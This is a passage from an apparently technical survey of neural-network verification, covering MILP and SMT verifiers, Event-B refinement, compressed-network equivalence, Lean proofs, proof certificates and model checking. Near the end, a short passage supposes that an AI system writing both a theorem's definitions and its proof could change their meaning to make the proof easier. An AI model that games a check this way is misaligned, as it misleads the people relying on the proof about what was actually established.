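During its search, Reluplex repeatedly tightened the bounds on the neurons' values. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, these bounds often showed whether each of the others was active or inactive.

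Bounds are just as important before the search starts. They appear in the constraints of the MILP encoding, so it can't be written without them, and loose bounds weaken it. If we only knew that a and b lie between −10 and 10, the encoding would still be correct, but with fractional d and e the maximum would be 11 instead of 3, and the solver would have to split cases even to prove y ≤ 3.5. Tools therefore first compute bounds for every neuron, often with interval arithmetic.

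The bounds also show which ReLUs are stable. Both ReLUs are always active within distance 0.1 of (0.7, 0), so the MILP needs no integer variables and a single linear program can prove that the network is robust there. But each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured both effects with their tool MIPVerify. On one digit-recognition network, it needed 3.5 seconds per image on average. They then removed its optimisations one at a time:

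- MIPVerify starts with interval arithmetic and uses slower linear programs only where they could still settle a ReLU. Using linear programs from the start raised the time to 7.8 seconds.
- It computes bounds only for images close to the one under study. With bounds that covered every possible image, the time was 58 seconds.
- It uses separate lower and upper bounds for each neuron. Replacing them with a symmetric range, so that −1 to 9 becomes −9 to 9, raised the time to 77 minutes.

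The networks themselves also differed greatly in how long they took to verify:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

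Certified training minimises a proved upper bound on the worst-case error, while adversarial training uses examples from simulated attacks. The first two networks have the same structure, but the one with more unstable ReLUs took almost 40 times as long to verify. The last network was the slowest to verify despite having the fewest ReLUs. One likely reason is that MIPVerify could not rule out any wrong digits in advance, whereas it ruled out six or seven of the nine for the first network.

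For the first network, MIPVerify determined whether each test image could be misclassified if each pixel changed by up to 0.1. It found that 4.38% of the images could be, while a strong attack had found counterexamples for only 4.11%. Tjeng and colleagues also report that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although they took Reluplex's times from another paper.

The largest network in the MIPVerify experiments had 107,496 units, and the verifier reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. But this network misclassified 73% of the unmodified test images, so the result doesn't show that accurate networks of this size are easy to verify.

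### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Urban and Miné report that an early version running on four cores could verify each ACAS Xu benchmark within an hour. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that replaces the Reluplex procedure with DeepSoI by default. DeepSoI adds up how far the current values are from satisfying the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. Marabou also recomputes the neuron bounds whenever the search reaches a new state. It can instead pass the whole problem to Gurobi as a MILP, because each approach does well on some problems that are hard for the other.

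Marabou accepts constraints that users write by hand, so it can check more than standard image classifiers. Researchers used it to check whether cluster users could get their jobs scheduled earlier by Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on computer clusters, if they misstated the resources they need. Marabou proved that they could not for most of the job profiles tested, but it also found violations.

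NeuralSAT is a more recent form of the same idea, and CoVeNN used it as one of its two underlying verifiers. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built it on DPLL(T), the search algorithm inside modern SMT solvers. Each ReLU has a true-or-false variable for "active", and the search repeats these steps:

1. Choose an undecided ReLU, make it active or inactive, and work out what follows from the clauses recorded so far.
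2. Use linear programming to check whether the choices are compatible, then compute new bounds by abstract interpretation. If the bounds show that no counterexample is possible under these choices, there is a conflict. If they show that another ReLU is now stable, fix it too.
3. After a conflict, find the choices that caused it, record a clause that forbids the combination, and return to an earlier point in the search.
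4. After 300 branches or 50 seconds, start again with a different order of choices, but keep the recorded clauses.

A short clause can exclude a huge number of cases. In the largest network tested, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved only 16 of them, so it could rule out as many as 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations.

NeuralSAT proved 58 of 60 difficult robustness queries with restarts and 38 without. This test did not switch off the clauses, so it doesn't measure how much they help on their own. They are not essential for these queries, since α,β-CROWN records no such clauses and proved all 60. With a limit of 15 minutes per query, NeuralSAT decided 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries. Another verifier, nnenum, decided all 186, including those on which Reluplex had timed out.

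*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) extended NeuralSAT's design in a tool called VeriStable, which makes further use of stable neurons. NeuralSAT entered every regular-track benchmark in the 2026 competition without tuning and finished fourth. Marabou did not take part.

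## Design by refinement

In design by refinement, developers start with an abstract specification and turn it into a program in small steps, proving each step correct. The solvers in the previous section instead check a network that already exists.

A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. Similarly, a specification that lets y be any number from 0 to 2 refines a looser one that allows 0 to 2.5. The running example refines both, because its outputs always lie between 0 and 2. It does not refine a specification that allows only 0 to 1.5, because it returns 2 at (1, 0).

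If the finished program C refines an intermediate version B, and B refines the first specification A, then C refines A, so developers don't have to compare C with A directly. However, a program that never returns anything would also pass the check for refinement, since it does nothing that the specification forbids. Developers therefore have to prove as well that the program returns a result for every input the specification covers.

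Abstraction refinement is a different idea despite its name: it makes a model more precise after a spurious counterexample.

### The B method and Event-B

The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial created the B method for software and later Event-B for whole systems, such as a train and its signals. A development in B goes through these steps:

1. The developer writes an abstract machine. It has variables, an invariant that must always hold, and operations that say what may change but not how.
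2. A tool generates proof obligations, the formulas that must be true for the machine to be consistent. *pyeb* (2025) gives an example: if the invariant says that a relation r is a function, then each event that changes r must leave it a function.
3. The developer writes a more concrete machine, which adds details or replaces abstract variables with ones closer to the code. In the second case, as *Towards Scalable Modeling of Biology in Event-B* (2021) explains, the machine needs a gluing invariant, a formula that relates the old variables to the new ones.
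4. The tool generates further obligations, which state that each concrete operation does only what the abstract one allows.
5. After enough refinements, the last machine contains only ordinary program statements, and a translator turns it into a language such as Ada or C.

In one such step for the running example, the abstract machine has a variable y and an operation that sets y to any number from 0 to 2.5. The concrete machine replaces y with p and q, which it sets to max(0, x1 + x2) and max(0, x1 − x2). The gluing invariant is y = p + q. The obligation is then to prove that p + q lies between 0 and 2.5 for all allowed inputs. The upper bound is the same condition as the weakest precondition for y ≤ 2.5, and an SMT solver can prove it in the same way.

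In Event-B, events replace operations. Each event has a guard, a condition that must hold for the event to happen. One proof obligation, guard strengthening, requires the guard of a concrete event to imply the guard of the abstract event it refines. Otherwise the concrete event could happen when the abstract event could not.

*Foundations of the B Method* describes refinement through a long chain of machines as a way to split a complex proof into many simpler ones.

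The best-known B project is the automatic train control software of line 14, the first driverless line of the Paris metro. Its engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. The mailing-list post *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* reports 27,800 proof obligations, almost 92% of which the tool proved automatically. Guiding the proofs of the other 2,250 or so took the engineers 7.1 person-months, not counting the time they spent writing the models.

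These proofs cover only the safety-critical functions, and they assume the hardware runs the code correctly. The trains use a coded processor to detect hardware errors. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* reports that the software is still in use after more than 25 years and a recent extension of the line. CLEARSY sells Atelier B, the tool used in the project, so it is not a neutral source.

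### Why training is not refinement

Urban and Miné note that refinement requires a large specification effort and suits software that developers build from the ground up. Every line of the final code traces back to a design decision that somebody proved correct. The weights of a neural network come from an optimisation algorithm, so they don't trace back to such decisions. Networks also have no natural gluing invariants, because nobody knows in advance what a hidden neuron will represent.

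Training steps cannot serve as the chain either, because training reduces the average error on a set of examples, while refinement restricts behaviour on every input. Suppose the network in the running example returns 1.4 at (0.7, 0) but should return 1.61. A training step could correct this by raising the weight on p from 1 to 1.3, but the network would then return 2.6 at (1, 1) and violate y ≤ 2.5, which held before the step.

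Researchers have adapted refinement to machine learning in three ways. They treat the network as one component of a refined system, check a trained network against a reference model, or prove that a compressed network stays close to the original. Little has been published on these approaches, especially the first two.

### The network as a component of a refined system

A system model can include a neural network as a black box with a contract. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) applies this to a self-driving car that has to pull over and stop at a given point. A decision module switches between an AI controller, which normally drives the car, and a simple fallback controller, which follows fixed rules.

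In the last stage of the manoeuvre, the car must always be able to stop in time by braking comfortably. The distance left must therefore be at least v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the comfortable braking rate. At 10 metres per second and with b = 2, for example, the car needs 25 metres. Kobayashi and colleagues model this stage with three machines:

1. The first machine has only the car's position and speed. Its single event, apart from initialisation, moves the car to any new position and speed that satisfy the stopping condition, the speed limit and the physical limits on acceleration and braking.
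2. The second machine adds the controllers and splits the event into four, one for each pair of current and next controller. The AI may have control only if the stopping condition would still hold after one more cycle of full acceleration. To ensure this, the decision module looks two cycles ahead.
3. The third machine describes the fallback controller, which cruises at constant speed and then brakes at rate b. With 65 metres left at 10 metres per second, it would cruise for 4 seconds and brake for 5.

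Guard strengthening connects the last two machines. In the second machine, the guards require the new position and speed to be safe. In the third, they describe what the fallback controller does, such as cruising for one cycle, and the proof shows that this is always safe. The proofs also helped with the design, since Kobayashi and colleagues derived the two-cycle rule while trying to prove that switching preserves the invariant.

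They used the same three steps for an earlier stage, in which the car changes lanes behind another vehicle. They had to write new machines because the safety conditions were different. The Event-B tool Rodin generated the proof obligations, but its automatic provers handle real numbers poorly, so they had to prove every obligation manually.

The result assumes very little about the AI, which may do anything the guards allow. But the guards include the speed limit, and the study does not include a real network, so nobody checked that one would obey the limit. The models also leave out sensor errors and assume the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed.

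The 2025 case study for ABZ, a conference on B and related methods, involved a neural car controller. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) addresses it using a prover for differential dynamic logic, which was also used for the control envelopes described earlier.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) connected a real image-recognition network to a B model. Their train drives through a shunting yard and uses the network to detect signals. They had already verified the steering logic on the assumption that the network makes no mistakes. They then ran 500 simulations for each of several set-ups, using images from real track videos.

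Two safeguards were tested for a network that detects railway signals. A safety shield compares the network's detections with a map of the signals. It ignores any detection where the map shows no signal, and stops the train if the network detects nothing where the map shows one. A certificate checker rejects any detection that it can't confirm with classical image processing.

| Safeguards | Distance travelled | Runs without a dangerous situation |
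|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Shield | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Checker | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Both | 216.8 | 63.0% |

Without safeguards, the train was safe only because it soon stopped for a signal that wasn't there. The checker removed every false detection but also rejected many correct ones. If it rejected a real stop signal, the train could run past the signal even with the shield in place. The proof about the steering logic was still valid, but it relied on a false assumption about the network, and refining the steering logic cannot correct that assumption.

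### A trained network as an implementation

Developers can also train the network first and then check whether it implements a specification. The check is easiest when an exact reference model exists, such as the table that the ACAS Xu networks approximate.

In *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025) replaced one controller of a self-balancing Segway robot with a neural network that has one hidden neuron and one output neuron. The original controller computes P·e + D·d, where e and d are its inputs and P and D are constants.

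The network's outputs differ slightly from the original controller's, so it can't be an exact refinement. Attala and colleagues therefore define conformance within a tolerance ε, which requires the network to refine a looser version of the controller whose outputs may vary by up to ε. The tolerance applies only to output values. The network must still accept inputs and produce outputs in the order the specification requires.

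The proof uses Isabelle, a proof assistant, for the communication between components and Marabou for the numerical part. Marabou can't compare the network with a formula over a continuous range directly, so the team divided the range of each input into 100 intervals. The original controller is monotonic, so its outputs over an interval lie between its values at the two ends. If the network stays less than ε above the lower value and less than ε below the upper one, it is within ε of the original everywhere in the interval. Marabou proved this for ε = 0.085, with values scaled to the range from 0 to 1.

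*Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock of the same group, proves that if Q refines P and a network conforms to Q within ε, then the network also conforms to P within ε. Engineers can thus refine a system in the usual way until they have isolated a suitable controller, and only then replace it with a network. Properties of the original system carry over, but with a tolerance on the values. Unlike ordinary refinement, conformance loses precision when repeated, because the tolerances add up.

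The method covers only controllers that read all their inputs, produce all their outputs and keep no state between cycles. Attala and colleagues know of no earlier work that applies this style of verification to software with neural networks. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from a network with two neurons, which gives little indication of how well the method would work on larger ones.

### Compressed networks and their originals

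Compression has produced more research because the original network f can serve as the specification for the compressed network g. Engineers often shrink a network before installing it on a small device. Quantisation stores its numbers with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights or whole neurons. The compressed network must usually satisfy |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in some region, which means that g refines a version of f with a tolerance of ε.

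In the running example, suppose the weight on p changes from 1 to 1.1, so the new output is 1.1·p + q. The change adds 0.1·p, which is at most 0.2 because p is at most 2. The old output never exceeds 2, so the new one never exceeds 2.2, and the claim y ≤ 2.5 still holds.

Tracking the difference between the two networks' outputs directly gives its exact range, 0 to 0.2. If a tool instead bounds each output separately, it gets 0 to 2 for the old network and 0 to 2.2 for the new one. Subtracting these ranges gives −2 to 2.2, because the subtraction doesn't account for both networks receiving the same input.

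Reusing old proofs also requires care. A proof that the old output is at most 2.5 shows only that the new output is at most 2.7. To prove y ≤ 2.5 for the new output, the engineer needs a proof that the old output is at most 2.3.

Early tools of this kind, such as ReluDiff, required both networks to have the same structure and could handle quantised weights but not quantised neuron values. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) extended the approach to networks whose weights and neuron values are both quantised. Rounding the neuron values adds a new error at every layer. A quantised neuron has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so the tool has to distinguish 18 combinations of neuron states instead of 9.

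QEBVerif first computes bounds on the difference between the original and quantised networks, layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose to prove the required error bound, it encodes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which makes the method complete. In one small example with nine possible inputs, the largest error was 0.044 with only the weights quantised and 0.067 with everything quantised, so a bound for the first case would not be valid for the second. Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on ACAS Xu and digit-recognition networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons and 4 to 10 bits per number. Tracking the difference directly proved many more error bounds than computing a range for each network and subtracting them, and the MILP step settled many of the remaining cases.

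Newer work changes what counts as equivalent. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) study pruned and retrained networks and find that tracking differences helps with some equivalence properties but not others. They propose a property that accounts for the network's confidence and gives guarantees for large parts of the input space, not just small regions around chosen examples.

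Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, require the two networks to agree within ε on only a given share of the inputs. They argue that the usual requirement of agreement on every input is too strict, because a single bad input would rule out a useful compressed network. Their tool also handles pruned neurons by replacing each one with a dummy neuron of value 0, so that the layers line up again.

In the running example, the change of weight shifts the output by at most 0.1 wherever p ≤ 1, which is 87.5% of the square. The other 12.5% lies in the corner around (1, 1). A system whose inputs fall mostly in that corner would usually have larger errors, so the percentage means little unless the assumed input distribution is realistic.

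The proved percentage can also be far below the true one. SimCert calculates it with Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for how much the difference between the networks varies. In a small example with one input variable, this guarantees agreement on 23.6% of inputs, compared with 13.9% for an older method that uses only the range of the difference. A direct calculation from the same linear bounds gives about 78%. That calculation is simple with one input variable but much harder with many, so Li and colleagues use an inequality instead.

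## Proof assistants and machine-checked results

In a proof assistant, the user writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks every step. Isabelle, Lean, Agda and Coq are proof assistants. Attala and colleagues used Isabelle for part of their Segway proof.

The logics of proof assistants can express much more than the formulas that SMT solvers handle. A user can define derivatives, probabilities or the meaning of a programming language, and then prove a theorem about every network of a given kind. But no algorithm can prove every true statement in such a logic, so the user has to guide the proof. According to Urban and Miné, the only limits on what a proof assistant can prove are the user's ingenuity, time and dedication.

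### Tactics and the trusted kernel

In Lean, the claim y ≤ 2.5 for the running example looks like this:

```
theorem bound (x1 x2 : ℝ) (h1 : -1 ≤ x1) (h2 : x1 ≤ 1)
    (h3 : -1 ≤ x2) (h4 : x2 ≤ 1) :
    max 0 (x1 + x2) + max 0 (x1 - x2) ≤ 5 / 2 := by
  rcases max_cases 0 (x1 + x2) with ⟨ha, ha'⟩ | ⟨ha, ha'⟩ <;>
  rcases max_cases 0 (x1 - x2) with ⟨hb, hb'⟩ | ⟨hb, hb'⟩ <;>
  linarith
```

The first three lines state the theorem, and the last three contain tactics, which are commands that build the proof. Each `rcases` splits one ReLU into its two cases, and together the splits give the same four cases as before. In each case, `linarith` searches for a sum of the known inequalities that contradicts the negated claim.

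Tactics are complicated programs and may contain bugs, but a bug in a tactic can't make Lean accept a false theorem. Every tactic has to produce a proof in the basic rules of the logic, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof. The user therefore has to trust the kernel but not the tactics.

The classic successes of proof assistants took a lot of work. CompCert is a C compiler with a Coq proof that the compiled program behaves like the source code, provided the source has no undefined behaviour. Urban and Miné describe the proof effort as massive, although engineers who use the compiler don't have to prove anything. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took some 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof and about 20 person-years.

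### Networks and training code

Certigrad (2017) was an early system for training neural networks inside Lean. Its developers proved that the gradients it computes are correct on average, even for models that make random choices, but the running system used floating-point numbers instead of real numbers and called an unverified library for matrix operations. Brucker and Stell (2023) built tools for importing a trained network into Isabelle and proving safety or correctness properties there, as George, Cruden and colleagues recount in *TORCHLEAN* (2026).

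TorchLean, by George and colleagues, covers both training and verification. Normally, one program trains a network, another exports it and a third verifies the exported copy, and these programs may handle details such as padding differently. TorchLean instead defines the network once. The user writes a model much as in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of basic operations such as matrix multiplication and ReLU.

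Each operation's definition works for several kinds of numbers. With real numbers, the graph is a mathematical function that users can prove theorems about. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, it is a program that runs, and with intervals, it computes bounds on the outputs. The type of each array includes its shape, so Lean rejects a model whose layers don't fit together. Lean also distinguishes adding a bias along the right axis from adding it along the wrong one, a mistake that can otherwise go unnoticed because the result still looks plausible.

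The main theorem is about backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives for training. It works backwards through the graph and adds up the contributions wherever a value feeds into several operations. For a graph G over the real numbers, George and colleagues prove that

```
backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ · s
```

where DG(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives at x, and s gives a weight to each output. The theorem assumes that the derivative rule for each single operation is correct, which takes a separate proof for each operation.

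At (0.7, 0) in the running example, both ReLUs are active. With s = 1, backpropagation passes the value 1 from y to p and q, and then to a and b. x1 receives 1 + 1 = 2, and x2 receives 1 − 1 = 0. These are the derivatives of y, which equals 2·x1 near this point. A ReLU has no derivative at 0, so for functions that use ReLUs, George and colleagues prove a version for individual points, with conditions that exclude points like (0, 0).

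They also list which parts of the system they have proved and which they take on trust:

| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation computes the true derivative | Proved for real numbers |
| The graph means the same as the user's program | Proved for a simple class of programs without training steps |
| The computed bounds contain every possible value | Proved for some operations |
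| Certificates from outside verifiers | A small Lean program checks each one |
| GPU code and hardware arithmetic follow the definitions | Assumed |

The verification experiments are small. In one, a Lean checker certified 318 of 360 digit images as robust to changes of up to 0.02 per input value. The model classified 349 of the 360 correctly without any changes. But the model was a linear classifier, which is much easier to verify than a neural network.

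In another experiment, George and colleagues tried to prove 30 properties of networks for MNIST digits. Interval bounds computed in Lean proved none. CROWN, which bounds each neuron with linear functions, proved six in Lean, and its faster version took 14 seconds. An outside program with a stronger version of CROWN bounded 13 in about 8 seconds, but its results don't count as Lean results until Lean has checked them. Even the six results from CROWN in Lean rely on Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel can't reason about, so they are weaker than a theorem like the one about backpropagation.

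Training with precisely defined arithmetic is extremely slow. George and colleagues timed one stage of training a neural controller, the search for states that violate a stability condition. It took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long, in TorchLean, which simulated each floating-point operation bit by bit. TorchLean can use a GPU instead, but then the user has to trust the GPU code.

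### Proof certificates

Proof assistants can also help to check the results of faster verifiers. Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running it through the network, but a verifier usually offers no evidence when it reports that a property holds, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Verifiers such as NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN have around 20,000 lines of code each, and several tools have wrongly reported false properties as proved. Even the yearly competition can miss such errors, because the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. Ladner and colleagues explain that they therefore detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

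Proving a whole verifier correct is rarely practical. Instead, the verifier can output a proof certificate for a much simpler program to check. Cordeiro and colleagues note that only this checker then needs a correctness proof.

Most certificates for ReLU networks rely on Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some combination of them gives an obvious contradiction. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, writes the constraints as Av ≤ b. A certificate is then a vector λ of non-negative numbers with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. If there were a solution v, then 0 = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible.

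In the running example, a certificate for the claim y ≤ 3.5 consists of seven constraints and their multipliers. The constraints on p and q come from the upper sides of Planet's triangles.

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| a = x1 + x2 | ½ |
| b = x1 − x2 | ½ |
| p ≤ a/2 + 1 | 1 |
| q ≤ b/2 + 1 | 1 |
| y = p + q | 1 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 < y (the negated claim) | 1 |

The checker multiplies each constraint by its number and adds up the left-hand and right-hand sides. All the variables cancel, leaving 3.5 < 3. This is false, so no counterexample exists. The checker must also confirm that a and b lie between −2 and 2, because the triangles depend on these bounds.

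For y ≤ 2.5, the same sum gives 2.5 < 3, which isn't a contradiction. The certificate then needs a tree of case splits, with a contradiction at each leaf. The three cases from the SMT search can serve as the leaves, because y is at most 2 in each. The checker confirms the contradiction at every leaf and checks that the splits cover every case.

### Marabou's certificates and their checkers

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou. The simplex method already works by adding multiples of equations to each other, so Marabou only has to record the multipliers. Bound tightening was harder to certify, because Marabou may tighten bounds thousands of times in one run, and storing a proof each time would use too much memory. Marabou instead keeps two vectors per variable, which justify the variable's current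 lower and upper bounds directly from the bounds given at the start or added by a split. Some bounds follow from the ReLU itself and not from any linear equation. Marabou records these as separate lemmas, along with the rule it used.

A test of proof production in the Marabou verifier used 113 true properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than finding them. However, Marabou ran without some of its bound-tightening methods, which could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown compared with the full version of Marabou is probably larger.

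Of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the certificates, 77 failed the check, affecting 16 of the 113 properties. Isac and colleagues passed each failed leaf to an SMT solver with exact arithmetic, which proved all 77 in under 20 seconds each. Marabou's answers were therefore right, even though some of its proofs were wrong. This suggests using a fast verifier for most of the proof and a slower, more exact solver to repair the leaves that fail.

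Certificates can become very large because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. A counterexample is always short, but a method that gave a short certificate for every true property would prove that NP = coNP, an open question in complexity theory. Tools can still remove unnecessary steps from a proof. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made proofs 37–82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30–88%.

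Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, and nobody has proved it correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant, and proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. The proof is by induction on the certificate's tree. Farkas' lemma covers the leaves, and at each split, any solution must belong to one of the two branches.

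The new checker accepted all 456 certificates in Desmartin and colleagues' test, which came from networks with 137 and 32 ReLUs. It took about 25 seconds per certificate on average, compared with 5 to 6 seconds for Marabou to verify the property and at most 0.03 seconds for the old checker. They attribute part of the delay to their use of simple lists, which faster data structures could replace. They left out certificates of 5 MB or more and turned off the ReLU-based lemmas, so the test doesn't measure how the checker performs on Marabou's hardest proofs.

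### A shared format for other verifiers

Farkas vectors suit Marabou because it uses the simplex method, but most leading verifiers work differently. What they have in common is that they split ReLUs into cases. The format in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* therefore records only the splits. For y ≤ 2.5 in the running example, with N_1 and N_2 for the two ReLUs, the main part of the proof is:

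```
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (< N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))))
```

The proof is short but leaves more work to the checker, which uses the commercial solver Gurobi to show that each leaf contains no counterexample. The checker has only 800 lines of its own code, but users have to trust Gurobi as well. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer suggest running several solvers to guard against errors.

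They tested the format on 400 robustness properties, allowing 1,000 seconds per property for verification and checking combined. NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363, while Marabou and its checker completed 70. On convolutional networks, the counts were 177 and 1. These figures cover the verifier and checker together, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to the checker.

The new checker also accepts proofs from α,β-CROWN. Those proofs had a median of 180 leaves, compared with 36 for NeuralSAT, but the leaves were easier to check. A verifier that makes more splits can therefore produce proofs that are easier to check in parallel.

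Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose shrinking the network before proving anything about it. Their method removes groups of similar neurons and replaces them with an interval that covers their combined effect. A complete certificate combines a proof that the smaller network is safe with a proof that its outputs include all those of the original. In the running example, replacing q with the interval from 0 to 2 leaves one ReLU and gives y ≤ 4. This bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 3.5, so the method would have to put q back. Elboher and colleagues have not yet measured how much smaller the certificates become.

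They also mention a special-purpose language for proving that a verifier's bounding rules are sound. Such a proof covers the rules for every network, so the verifier doesn't need a new certificate each time. But it doesn't rule out bugs in the code that applies the rules.

### Learning theory

Some machine-checked proofs are about learning in general. MLCert (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) uses Coq to prove limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to measure its error. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple limit of this kind. If a finished model is tested on 10,000 new examples, the chance that its true error rate is more than 2 percentage points above the measured one is at most e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. A proof assistant can check this reasoning, but not the assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the test examples.

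More recently, Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025) formalised Hopfield networks, which are recurrent networks that can store patterns, in Lean. In the standard argument, updating one neuron at a time never raises a quantity called the energy, so the network settles into a stable state. George and colleagues have also proved results of this kind in TorchLean.

### Proofs written by AI systems

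The old objection that proofs take too long to write in proof assistants has become much weaker. In 2026, AI systems wrote long Lean proofs in research mathematics, including solutions to major open problems. Lean's kernel checks these proofs exactly as it checks a person's, so nobody has to trust the AI system or follow its reasoning.

Proofs about software should benefit too, since much of the work is routine cases. For machine learning, this could reduce the work of adding operations to a system like TorchLean, where each operation needs its own derivative rule and bounding rule. It would not by itself make the checked code run faster.

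People also still have to judge whether the theorem expresses the property they intended. Suppose two signs in the Lean theorem above were mixed up, so that its conditions read `1 ≤ x1` and `x1 ≤ -1`. No input satisfies both, so Lean would accept a proof of any bound, even y ≤ −100. The proof would be valid, but it would establish nothing about the network. For a real model, the reader also has to check the definitions behind the theorem, such as those of the layers and the number type. If an AI system writes these definitions as well as the proof, it may make the theorem easier to prove by changing its meaning.

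## Model checking of models, policies and closed loops

A model checker visits every reachable state of a finite-state model and either reports that a given property holds or returns a run that violates it. The user doesn't have to supply a proof. Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, invented the method in the 1980s, as Urban and Miné recount. It has been especially successful for hardware, because a chip has a finite number of states.

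### States, transitions and temporal logic

A model consists of states, including the initial states in which a run can start, and transitions that specify which state can follow which. For a lift, a state could record the floor, whether the door is open and whether the lift is moving. The simplest algorithm starts with the initial states and keeps adding every state that can follow one it has found, until there are no new states to add. If it finds a bad state, the path that led there is the counterexample.

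Preconditions and postconditions describe only the start and end of a run. Model checkers therefore use temporal logic, which can also describe the order of events:

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | φ holds in every state of the run | The door is always closed while the lift moves |
| F φ | φ holds now or at some later point | The lift eventually reaches the third floor |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds until then | The door stays closed until the lift stops |

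A safety property holds if a bad state never occurs, so a finite run can refute it. A liveness property holds if a good state eventually occurs, so only an infinite run can refute it. In a finite model, an infinite run must revisit a state, so the checker searches for a loop without a good state.

The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the model. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combinations. Three techniques reduce this problem, called state explosion:

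- Symbolic model checking stores sets of states as formulas. The formula x ≥ 10, for example, can stand for any number of states.
- Bounded model checking gives a solver a formula for only the first k steps. It can find errors near the start of a run but cannot prove that later steps contain none.
- Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) starts with a coarse model that tracks only a few facts, such as whether x is positive. If the coarse model has a counterexample that the real program cannot follow, the tool adds facts that rule it out and tries again. Microsoft has used CEGAR to check Windows device drivers, but for some programs the refinement never ends.

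### The running example as a single step and as a loop

A model checker that lists states one by one needs a finite set of inputs. If x1 and x2 take only the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, there are 25 inputs, and the checker can run the network on all of them. The largest output is 2, so y ≤ 3.5 and y ≤ 2.5 hold at all 25 points, while y ≤ 1.5 fails at the five points with x1 = 1. The check proves nothing about the points in between. For example, the claim that y is either 0 or at least 0.5 holds at all 25 points but is false at (0.1, 0), where y = 0.2.

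Model checking is also of little use for a single forward pass. Each run goes from an input to an output and stops, so temporal logic adds nothing to an ordinary postcondition. SMT and MILP solvers are a better choice because they cover all the real-valued inputs.

Model checking becomes useful when the network's output affects its next input. Suppose the network controls x1, while x2 is a setting that stays fixed during a run. Each run starts with x1 between 0 and 1, and each time step replaces x1 with x1 − y/2. The property to check is that x1 never falls below −1, written G(x1 ≥ −1).

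Bounded model checking with k = 3 chains three copies of the network together, which gives the solver six ReLUs instead of two. The solver finds no violation, but one could still occur at the fourth step or later. Induction covers every step. Substituting the formula for y shows that the new x1 is the smallest of 0, x1 and (x1 − |x2|)/2. If x1 is at least −1 now, all three are at least −1, so the property also holds after the next step and every step after that.

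Some properties are true but too weak for this argument. To prove such a property, k-induction assumes that it has held for k states in a row and proves it for the next one. A larger k makes the assumption stronger but the formula longer.

### Bounded model checking and k-induction for controllers

*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019) tested bounded model checking on three neural controllers. Its method computes the network's linear pieces over the relevant region and can be much faster than bounded model checking with Reluplex. For a pendulum controller, it found the first violation at step 51, after running for about 30 minutes.

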